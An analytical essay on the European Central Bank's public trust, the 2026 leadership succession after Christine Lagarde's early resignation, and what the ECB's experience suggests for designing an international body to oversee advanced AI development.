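Since 1999, the European Commission has asked people in its regular Eurobarometer surveys whether they trust the ECB. About half of respondents in the euro area did shortly before the financial crisis, but only about a third did by 2013 and 2014, after the worst of the debt crisis. Trust then recovered slowly. Dreher (2024), in *Trust in the ECB*, reports that 43% trusted the bank in autumn 2023 and 42% did not.

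The figures were 53% and 37% in the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), carried out between 12 March and 5 April 2026. Inflation had only just begun to rise then, so the survey doesn't show how people have reacted to inflation of 4%.

The table gives the percentage of people in selected countries who trust the ECB, who trust the European Parliament, and who agree that their voice counts in the EU.

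| Spring 2026 | Trust the ECB | Trust the European Parliament | "My voice counts in the EU" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area | 53% | 54% | 47% |
| Portugal | 80% | 78% | 54% |
| Germany | 60% | 58% | 54% |
| Estonia | 52% | 52% | 22% |
| Italy | 51% | 54% | 42% |
| France | 44% | 44% | 43% |
| Greece | 26% | 42% | 26% |
| Denmark (outside the euro) | 82% | 79% | 73% |

Within the euro area, trust in the ECB is highest in Portugal and lowest in Greece. Across the whole EU, it is highest in Denmark, which has kept its own currency. Danes also trust the European Parliament more than citizens of any other EU country do, so their trust in the ECB may have little to do with monetary policy.

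### What drives trust?

In most of these countries, people trust the ECB about as much as they trust the Parliament, although the two do different work. Dreher found the same pattern in the ECB's own survey, which asks the same consumers every month to rate institutions from 0 to 10. People who gave the ECB a high score tended to give high scores to the European Commission, their national central bank and even the United Nations. Much of the apparent trust in the ECB therefore seems to be trust in institutions generally.

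Greece is an exception. Greeks trust the Parliament far more than the ECB, and only 28% trust the Commission, which was in the troika with the ECB. This suggests they still resent the rescue programmes, though the survey had no question about their reasons.

People do not seem to judge the bank mainly by its inflation mandate. Trust fell during the debt crisis, although inflation was never far from the aim. When inflation surged in 2022, the share of people who trusted the bank fell below the share who did not, but it soon recovered to its pre-pandemic level. Research by Rehm and Ulrich, summarised by Högenauer and Mendes, also finds that unemployment and public debt affect trust in the ECB more than inflation does.

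Many people also don't know what the ECB is responsible for. Dreher cites a Dutch survey in which more than 70% thought controlling inflation was the national government's job, while just over half named the ECB. Someone who blames the government for high prices has no reason to trust the ECB less because of them.

A smaller group of respondents has no trust in the bank at all. Their share rose from about 9% in 2020 to 12% in December 2023, and nearly 80% of them gave the same answer a month later. Such distrust is most common among people with the lowest incomes. These respondents also expect higher inflation, but it is unclear whether their distrust causes this expectation or results from it.

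### Judging results without an agreed goal

An argument from results needs a standard that the institution being judged did not choose. Voters have to judge the ECB against a figure for price stability that the bank sets itself and has revised twice. Both revisions had good economic reasons, since very low inflation leaves less room to cut interest rates in a recession, but they changed what counted as success. Inflation of 0.2% in 2016 was a failure under the 2003 definition, though it would have met the original one of below 2%.

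A good average for the euro area can hide large differences between countries. In November 2026, according to Xinhua, inflation was 2.2% in Slovakia and 6.1% in Lithuania. If a saver in each country has €10,000 in an account that pays 2%, then over a year at those inflation rates the Slovak loses about €20 in purchasing power and the Lithuanian almost €400. A Lithuanian with a large fixed-rate mortgage gains, because wages tend to rise with prices while the debt does not. The ECB sets one policy for the whole euro area, so it cannot correct these differences between countries. Good results for the euro area as a whole do not give the Lithuanian saver a reason to accept the loss.

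### Trust is not authorisation

High trust helps a central bank, partly because people who believe it will control inflation are less likely to demand higher wages in advance. High trust is also evidence against the claim that Europeans reject the ECB. The European Commission (2025) found that 83% of people in the euro area supported the single currency, the highest share it had recorded.

But the surveys measure whether people trust the ECB, and nobody asks them whether it should have the power to choose between less inflation and more growth. In Estonia, 52% trust the bank but only 22% feel that their voice counts in the EU, so at least some people trust it without feeling that they have a say. If the ECB's authority came from trust, it would also have much less authority in Greece, where trust is much lower, than in Portugal, and none of its defenders argues that. Its legal powers are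 the same in both countries because they come from the treaties. Trust can make those powers easier to use, but it cannot replace the consent they depend on.

### Would elected control do better?

Defenders can reply that every monetary policy has losers, whoever makes it. A finance minister who kept rates low to help borrowers would hurt savers, and might favour whichever group mattered more at the next election. Inflation could also be much higher under political control. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 and insisted on low interest rates. Turkey's official inflation rate reached 85.5% in October 2022, when the euro area's peaked at 10.6%. Turkey is an extreme case, with weak checks on its president in other fields too, but it fits what Binder found about political pressure elsewhere.

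This is a strong reply to anyone who wants politicians to set interest rates, but a weaker one to those who want them to set the central bank's goal. In Britain, where the government chooses the inflation target and parliament can amend the central bank's law, inflation peaked at 11.1%, also in October 2022. In the United States, where Congress can also amend the central bank's law, it peaked at 9.1% that June. The three economies differed in their exposure to the energy shock, so these peaks are only a rough comparison, but they provide no evidence that treaty protection brought the euro area lower inflation than an ordinary statute would have.

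The comparison does not bear on the older argument that governments sharing a currency could impose inflation on one another's voters. No one knows whether they would, because euro-area politicians have never had the power to choose the inflation target.

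## Did the leadership change of 2026 respect the ECB's independence?

Euro-area governments choose the six members of the ECB's Executive Board, though they cannot choose the bank's inflation target. In October 2026 the bank's president, Christine Lagarde, announced that she would leave almost nine months early, before a French presidential election that the far right might win. Many people suspected that she wanted the current leaders to pick her successor.

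### How governments fill a seat

Filling a vacancy on the board takes four steps:

1. The president of the Eurogroup asks the euro countries to nominate candidates by a deadline.
2. The Council recommends a candidate to the European Council. Only euro countries vote, and the recommendation needs the support of 72% of them, representing at least 65% of the euro area's population.
3. The European Parliament and the ECB's Governing Council give their opinions.
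4. The leaders of the euro countries make the appointment in the European Council. They too need a "reinforced qualified majority", according to the Council of the EU's *Appointment of the European Central Bank executive board* (2026).

A candidate needs the support of 72% of the 21 euro countries, which means at least 16, as The Brussels Times' *France and Germany candidates set for crucial ECB leadership vote* (2026) explains. Six countries can therefore block a candidate, and so can any group with more than 35% of the population. France and Germany have about 42% between them, so they can block a candidate together, but neither can alone.

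The leaders must ask for the Parliament's opinion but need not follow it. In October 2012 the Parliament voted 325 to 300 against Yves Mersch, because the governments had not proposed a woman for an all-male board. The leaders appointed him the following month.

Only the Court of Justice can dismiss a board member, and the bank has never asked it to. But the Statute does not restrict when or why a member may resign, and the successor gets a full eight-year term rather than the remainder of the old one. A member who resigns early can therefore change which governments make the next appointment.

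Governments have sometimes pressed a board member to resign. Mario Draghi's appointment as president in 2011 gave Italy two seats on the board and risked leaving France with none. Italy's government publicly urged its other board member, Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, to resign. He objected that this pressure conflicted with the bank's independence, but left at the end of the year, 17 months before his term expired.

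### Lagarde's resignation

The first reports that Lagarde might leave early came in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *ECB chief Lagarde reportedly plans to quit before Macron term ends* cited the *Financial Times*, whose source said that she had not settled on a date but wanted French president Emmanuel Macron and German chancellor Friedrich Merz to have the main say over her successor. The bank replied that she had made no decision (Mealha, 2026, *ECB says 'no decision made' on Lagarde's potential early exit amid reports*). A week earlier, the governor of the Bank of France, François Villeroy de Galhau, had said that he would step down in June, more than a year early, which allowed Macron to fill France's other seat on the Governing Council before the French presidential election too.

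By mid-September, governments were already negotiating a "grand package" covering three of the bank's most senior posts, according to The Irish Times' *European capitals in talks over who will succeed Christine Lagarde at ECB* (2026). The ECB (2026) announced on 29 October that Lagarde would step down on 7 February 2027, although her term ran until the end of October that year.

Lagarde told reporters that day that she wanted more freedom to speak about public issues beyond monetary policy. The bank's independence required her to stay politically neutral, but she no longer felt able to keep silent about international questions. Xinhua's *Lagarde's early exit raises questions over ECB independence, policy outlook* (2026) notes that she has not said she meant to influence the choice of her successor.

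Lagarde's explanation may be sincere, but it does not account for the date, since she could have spoken just as freely after leaving in June. The February report suggests a second motive but relies on one anonymous source. She must at least have known the effect of her timing. The leaders had chosen her in July 2019, four months before she took office. On the same timetable, they would have chosen her successor in the summer of 2027, with a new French president taking part.

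### The package of November

Two candidates for the presidency had come forward by the 6 November deadline, as The Brussels Times' *ECB succession race begins as euro area nominates two for top role* (2026) reports. Pablo Hernández de Cos, a former governor of the Bank of Spain, ran the Bank for International Settlements, a Basel-based organisation of central banks. Klaas Knot, the former president of the Dutch central bank, had a reputation for favouring higher interest rates.

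A week later, Euronews' *France and Germany near deal on De Cos for ECB top job* (2026) cited Spanish reports that the two largest countries had almost agreed on the bank's top jobs, with de Cos as the favourite. On 20 November, France nominated the economist Laurence Boone and Germany nominated the Princeton professor Markus Brunnermeier for the two other seats. Europa Press' *Alemania y Francia formalizan sus candidatos a la cúpula del BCE* (2026) presented the nominations as clearing the way for de Cos. No other country nominated anyone, so both seats were uncontested.

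On 26 November the leaders settled all three appointments at a summit in Brussels.

| Outgoing member | Departure | Scheduled end of term | Chosen successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christine Lagarde (France), president | 7 February 2027 | October 2027 | Pablo Hernández de Cos (Spain) |
| Isabel Schnabel (Germany) | 3 January 2027 | December 2027 | Laurence Boone (France) |
| Philip Lane (Ireland), chief economist | 31 May 2027 | May 2027 | Markus Brunnermeier (Germany) |

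France gave up the presidency, but both France and Germany kept seats on the board. Macron called the three nominees "a balanced team", according to Xinhua's *Eurozone countries agree to nominate Spain's Hernandez de Cos* (2026). El Español's *Hernández de Cos vence al halcón holandés Knot y presidirá el BCE* (2026) reports that the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, was absent and had delegated his vote to Macron, and it describes the outcome as a German betrayal of the Netherlands.

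Board members are supposed to serve the whole euro area, so nationality should not count as a qualification, but in practice it helped determine who could be a candidate. Knot was also at a disadvantage because another Dutchman, Frank Elderson, already sat on the board.

The leaders announced all three names before consulting the Parliament or the bank, although formally they decide last, after hearing from both. The Council adopted its formal recommendation on the day of the summit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Council seeks Hernández de Cos as ECB president* (2026). The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Spain's former central bank head chosen as next European Central Bank president* (2026), called the remaining steps "formalities".

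Observador's *Hernández de Cos é ouvido esta segunda-feira para corrida à presidência* (2026) reported that Hernández de Cos's parliamentary hearing was set for 7 December. He told the economic affairs committee that he would act decisively to defend price stability, according to an *El Correo* headline collected in Crónica Central's *Hernández de Cos comparece ante la Eurocámara como candidato a la presidencia* (2026). The European Council was due to make the formal appointments later that month.

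Governments are replacing four of the six board members in this round (Cotrim, 2026, *Conheça os seis nomes que vão conduzir a política monetária europeia*). The fourth is the vice-president, whose term ended in May 2026. The Statute gave the first board members terms of different lengths so that their seats would not all fall vacant together, but over the years the end dates have bunched up again. Even if nobody had resigned, three terms would have ended between May and December 2027, so governments would probably still have bargained over several seats, though with a different French president.

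### The case for choosing early

Two German economists supported Lagarde's decision. Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo Institute in Munich, warned of a significant risk that a radical candidate would win in France and welcomed the chance to fill the post first. Marcel Fratzscher, who heads the research institute DIW in Berlin, said that Lagarde had shown a strong sense of responsibility towards Europe and the bank.

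The bank's legal protection strengthens their argument. A president who took office in November 2027 would serve until 2035, and no government could remove them over policy. If a government hostile to the euro helped to install someone who shared its views, neither later governments nor the bank could easily correct the appointment. An independent institution therefore has a particular interest in who joins it.

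The voting rules limit the danger. France has about 19% of the euro area's population, so a President Marine Le Pen could not have appointed or vetoed a candidate alone. To block an appointment, she would have needed the support of five other countries, or of one as large as Italy. But leaders prefer to agree on such posts unanimously, and a French president who refused could have delayed the choice or demanded something in return. Choosing early therefore mainly avoided a difficult negotiation.

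### The objection

Markus Ferber, a German member of the European Parliament, asked whether the ECB, despite constantly emphasizing its independence, was making itself dependent on election dates in the member states. The board's eight-year term, longer than any national government's, is meant to keep its appointments separate from national elections, and a president who chooses a departure date with an election in mind undermines that separation.

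Fuest's reasoning is hard to turn into a general rule. If a president who sympathised with Le Pen resigned early so that her government, rather than the next one, could help choose the replacement, most people who praised Lagarde's sense of responsibility would probably call it an abuse. They could reply that Le Pen threatens the institution itself while Macron does not, but that is a political judgement about which voters have chosen well, and the head of a central bank is badly placed to make it.

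French voters also lose influence over the ECB's leadership. If de Cos serves his full term, the president they elect in 2027 will have no part in choosing the head of the ECB before leaving office in 2032. Nor will that president help fill France's seat on the board if Boone stays for eight years. If Le Pen wins, her voters will have good reason to complain that the outgoing president and an unelected official arranged these appointments before the election, though supporters of a losing candidate may not mind.

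The loss is limited, however. French voters elected Macron in 2022 for a term that includes the autumn of 2026, and elected politicians normally keep their powers until they leave office. Twenty other governments took part in the decision. The next French president will have a say in replacing two other board members, whose terms end in 2028 and 2031.

On the published evidence, nobody broke Article 130, since no government is known to have told Lagarde to leave or offered her anything for leaving. The case would be much more serious if Macron had asked her to resign before the election. But the appearance of political timing can damage the bank even if she acted entirely on her own initiative. It is harder to convince the public that the ECB ignores elections when it sets interest rates if its president seems to have considered one in deciding when to leave.

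### The deal of 1998

Governments bargained over the president's term before the bank had opened. At a summit in Brussels in May 1998, most wanted Wim Duisenberg, a Dutchman, as the first president, but President Jacques Chirac of France insisted on Jean-Claude Trichet, the governor of the Bank of France. After about half a day of argument, the leaders appointed Duisenberg for the eight years that the treaty prescribed, and he declared that because of his age he did not want to serve the full term. The leaders also agreed that the next president would be French.

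Duisenberg said that he would decide for himself when to leave. He stayed until the end of October 2003, and Trichet took over the next day. Formally, Duisenberg resigned voluntarily, which the treaty permitted. But the governments had made his declaration a condition of his appointment, and had chosen his successor five years before the post became vacant.

The 1998 deal was the clearer breach of the spirit of independence. Chirac and the other leaders got a candidate who still needed their votes to agree to a shorter term, whereas Lagarde no longer needed anything from the governments when she announced her departure. In both cases, though, voluntary resignation was a way to shorten an eight-year term that the treaty presents as fixed.

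### Choosing a person instead of a policy

Governments may not instruct the ECB, but they can lawfully influence it through appointments. No single government chooses the bank's leaders, so governments have to bargain with one another. The outcome may reflect national prestige and agreements on other posts as well as the candidates' views on inflation.

The candidates' views may also have mattered in 2026. Analysts at Commerzbank, a German bank, studied de Cos's speeches and concluded that he leaned towards lower interest rates. One of them, Marco Wagner, thought many governments would probably prefer such a president because their debts were rising. If so, the appointment process brings back some of the temptation that independence was meant to remove, because an indebted government has a reason to choose the opposite of Rogoff's conservative banker.

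The evidence for this inference about motives is thin. De Cos supported the ECB's large bond purchases during the pandemic, but so did most of the Governing Council. National balance is enough to explain the package. De Cos will have only one of 21 votes, and Holger Schmieding, chief economist of the bank Berenberg, expects little change in monetary policy because the council usually decides by consensus.

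If Schmieding is right, a president chosen with Le Pen's participation would not have changed much either, so protecting the bank from such a president was less urgent than Fuest suggested. The president matters more in an emergency, when there is little time to build a consensus, as Draghi's London speech of 2012 showed.

A different rule on vacancies would make timing a resignation less attractive. In the United States, someone who fills a vacated seat on the Federal Reserve's board serves only the rest of the predecessor's term. Under that rule, de Cos would have had to leave in October 2027, and the leaders, including the new French president, would have chosen again. But an ECB president with less than nine months in office would have little authority, and allowing reappointment would give him a reason to please the governments. The change would also require the ordinary treaty revision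 procedure.

A fixed timetable would be simpler. The treaties do not specify how long before a vacancy the leaders must choose a successor, so they could agree always to do it a year ahead. Macron and Merz would then have helped choose Lagarde's successor in autumn 2026 even if she had served her full term. A later French government might have tried to reopen the decision before the new president took office, but nobody could have accused Lagarde of arranging the date.

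## What does the ECB's experience imply for an international AI oversight body?

Several researchers have proposed overseeing the most advanced AI through an international body designed so that no single state could control it. The ECB has real power and that kind of independence, but few people designing an AI body have drawn on its experience. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the precedents that scholars use, which include the international aviation organisation, the UN's climate panel, financial standard-setters and arms control treaties, but not central banks. Even Christine Lagarde took nuclear non-proliferation agreements as the model when she called for global AI governance in June 2026 (The Next Web, 2026).

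*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (ICT4Peace, 2026) comes closer to the ECB's case, with a model based on the shared standards that governments agreed for certain banks after the 2008 financial crisis. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses central banks, but as a precedent for AI systems that govern people.

### Three proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty. It bans training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. A Coalition Technical Body administers the limits under an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China.

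The Council's two members, the United States and China, decide by consensus, so neither can direct the technical body alone, and either can veto what it does. In an emergency, the technical body's Director-General can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how such limits should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computation used in training. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for raising the cap, and the parties would have to agree to them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

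*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a much weaker body, an independent foundation registered in a country such as Sweden or Switzerland. It would assess what AI companies and investment funds say about who controls them. No contributor could provide more than 20% of its money, and no company or fund under assessment could have a seat. The foundation could not stop anyone, but it would make public that a company was going ahead without a convincing answer.

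Other proposals give one state or bloc the lead. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants "a US-led international forum". Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2026) would have the European Union lead.

At the end of 2026, the UN has a scientific panel on AI and a forum for dialogue (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found an AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). More countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). In November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking governments to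 create a framework with independent oversight within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

| | ECB | Scher and colleagues' technical body | Finke's organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | EU treaties | Treaty led by the US and China | Agreement among NATO countries and China |
| Main power | Sets monetary policy | Administers and proposes limits on training | Proposes conditions for relaxing a limit |
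| Who appoints its head | Euro-area leaders, by qualified majority | The US and China together | Left open |
| Who can overrule it | Nobody on policy, the Court of Justice on law | The US or China | The parties, by withholding agreement |
| Changing the treaty | Every member state must agree | The US and China must agree | The parties decide after five years |
| Leaving | No procedure for leaving the euro alone | 12 months' notice and loss of large AI chip clusters | Four months' notice, after extraordinary events |

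None of these proposals draws on the ECB's record in its design, so the following lessons for an AI body are inferences from that record.

### How hard should the treaty be to amend?

The case for a rigid AI treaty resembles the case for an independent central bank. A state that trusts its rivals to stop training AI models has a reason to resume its own training, much as a government that people trust to keep inflation low has a reason to create surprise inflation. If one state could easily loosen the rules, the others would not rely on them.

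But a numerical limit on training can become outdated within months, and the EU's member states needed more than 28 months to add two sentences to Article 136. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, then 28 months after a treaty was signed, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have required about eleven times as many operations at signing. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into such algorithms, but they accept that some progress may be impossible to stop. They also note that new ways of prompting could make an old model much more capable, which a limit on training would not prevent.

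The ECB's history suggests that a rigid treaty does not keep policy fixed. Where the mandate did not settle a question, the bank made its own choice and judges decided whether that choice was lawful. An AI oversight body with an outdated treaty would probably also interpret the text broadly, and its opponents would sue.

It would be safer to entrench only the body's purpose, its protection from any one state and its decision-making procedures, and to make numerical limits easier to change. The EU treaties similarly allow ordinary legislation to amend parts of the ECB's Statute. The draft by Scher and colleagues also separates technical limits from the main text, but because each Council member has a veto, one rival can keep an outdated limit in place. Alternatively, an emergency tightening could stand unless both members reject it, while any loosening would need both to agree. This may give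 the technical body more power than either government would accept.

An expiry date like Finke's would meet one of the main objections to the ECB, that today's voters never consented to its independence, because later governments would have a real chance to refuse. But while disagreement in the EU leaves the ECB's mandate in force, under Finke's plan a state that wanted to resume training could apparently end the limits by rejecting every condition and every extension. Finke suggests that agreement by only some of the parties might be enough, and warns that developers might spend the last months preparing for the limits to end.

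### Who is the principal when the members are rivals?

Rost argues that delegation to institutions such as central banks works because the principal can monitor the agent and revoke its powers. This argument fits the ECB poorly, since governments can change its mandate only by unanimous agreement. It fits Scher and colleagues' technical body better, because the Executive Council appoints and can recall the Director-General, sets the budget and can block decisions.

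The two members of this principal, the United States and China, are rivals. An inspection of a suspicious site needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The Director-General serves for four years and can have a second term if both governments agree, which is a reason not to offend either. The ECB's single eight-year term avoids that problem. The ECB's succession in 2026 suggests that governments should also choose a successor on a fixed date, so that an incumbent can't influence the choice by resigning early.

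Money could give the rivals further influence. Only Council members would fund the technical body, so while the Council has just two members, one of them must pay at least half the budget. The 20% cap on each contributor's share in *Who Can Say No?* would require at least five contributors.

Other countries would have less say than the smallest euro country has in the ECB. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but a change would need only the agreement of the Council's members to take effect. Scher and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a small Council can respond quickly. Other governments may still be hard to persuade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses plans for an American regulator and predicts that even US allies will be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body judge international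 standards.

The ECB ran into the most trouble when it had to decide who should bear losses or risks. An AI body would face similar choices, such as whether to allow a powerful medical model that could also help someone make a weapon. The technical staff could estimate the danger, but the member states should decide how much danger to accept and explain their decision publicly. A qualified majority, like the one for ECB appointments, would give smaller states some influence without giving each a veto. The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms.

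### Which court decides?

The EU has a common court, and the German Constitutional Court still rejected one of its rulings in 2020. Scher and colleagues' draft has no court. A state that suspects another of cheating asks it for an explanation, due within five days, and can then turn to the Executive Council. Because the Council decides by consensus, a finding against the United States or China would apparently require that government's consent. The draft bases this procedure partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention but leaves out the Convention's encouragement to take disputes to the International Court of Justice.

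It also gives companies and researchers no international court where they can argue that the technical body has exceeded its powers. They would probably sue in national courts, as Germans did when they objected to the ECB's bond purchases. A tribunal open to them would not prevent every national case, but national judges could refer questions to it.

Such a tribunal would have to work much faster than the European courts. Almost three years passed between the German court's questions about PSPP and its judgment, and a training run could finish in far less time. The body should also publish its reasons with each order, since the German judges' main objection to PSPP was the lack of reasons.

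No treaty can guarantee that a national court will accept an international ruling, particularly if the court objects on national constitutional grounds. In the German case, the European Commission settled for written commitments. Under the draft AI treaty, the Council could demand more monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows states to sabotage or bomb computing facilities. A treaty that allows such severe measures needs a slower, legal way to deal with disagreements between judges.

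### Should the body depend on national agencies?

The German court put pressure on the ECB through the Bundesbank. An AI body that acts through national agencies would be exposed to the same kind of pressure. Scher and colleagues would rely on states to ban large training runs, punish forbidden research and gather much of the intelligence. *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (Otto, 2025) describes a proposed treaty that would pause AI development when AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable. Many of those institutes belong to governments, so a government might also influence the judgement that triggers the pause.

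A government could also dismiss the agency's director or cut its budget. The ECB cases from Latvia and Slovenia suggest letting the director challenge dismissal before an international tribunal and forbidding states to impose costs the agency cannot bear.

Suppose a treaty like the draft is in force, and a company trains a model on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips at half their top speed. That is about 4.3 × 10²² operations a day, so the company's approved run of 9 × 10²³ operations will take 21 days. After ten days, the international body finds that the model is becoming far more capable than expected. The body lowers the limit to 5 × 10²³ as an emergency measure and orders the national agency to stop the run, which would otherwise pass the new limit in less than two days.

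The company goes to court. It argues that its parliament ratified a limit of 10²⁴ and that the body never weighed the cost of stopping. The judges forbid the agency to carry out the order unless the body gives convincing reasons within three months, the same period the German court allowed. The agency must break either the treaty or national law. It obeys the judges, and the company finishes its model about eleven weeks before that deadline.

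In 2020 the three months helped the ECB because the Bundesbank kept buying bonds during them. In this example, the same delay would defeat the order. The treaty should therefore specify what happens while the courts disagree. It could require the company to save the half-trained model and pause for 14 days. The body would have two days to send its reasons to an international tribunal, and the national court would put its questions to that tribunal. If the tribunal found the order unlawful, the company would have lost two weeks and could claim compensation. If it upheld the order, the pause would have kept the company from finishing a dangerous model.

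The national court could still lift the pause on constitutional grounds. Its government would then be in breach of the treaty, and the other members would have to decide how to respond.

Technology could make the body less dependent on national agencies. Scher and colleagues mention locks that would stop AI chips from working without several states' approval, and switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips, though their draft requires neither. A national court would find it harder to block such a shutdown. But the Bundesbank's role in PSPP also gave German citizens a way to demand an explanation from the ECB. If the body could switch off chips directly, people would need another court where they could bring complaints.

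### Where the comparison breaks down

Anyone can judge the ECB's results by the inflation figures, even though the bank chose its own target. An AI body would succeed by preventing a disaster, and nobody could be sure that the disaster would have happened without it. Finke warns that an absence of incidents while limits are in force is poor evidence that training would be safe without those limits. An AI body therefore could not rely on good results for its legitimacy as much as the ECB has.

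The euro also began within an existing legal order. National judges had been referring questions to the Court of Justice for decades, and most accepted its rulings. The United States and China share no such court. Legal conflict was possible even within the EU, and it is more likely between states that would have to create a tribunal and develop the habit of obeying it at the same time.

The governments that adopted the euro all wanted a common currency, though they disagreed about how to run it. Denmark could stay out without endangering the others. A limit on dangerous training fails if one capable country ignores it, so Scher and colleagues' draft allows action even against states that never signed. The argument that the ECB's members consented to its powers doesn't support acting against non-signatories. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* proposes starting with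 a coalition of willing states. That could work for a body that tests AI systems and shares its findings, but a ban would have to cover unwilling states too.

Fear might make cooperation easier than these differences suggest. Finke points out that states accepted international nuclear inspections because they feared nuclear war, and expects governments with a similar fear of AI to care less about their sovereignty. The ECB's history provides no evidence on this, because its members never faced a comparable danger.
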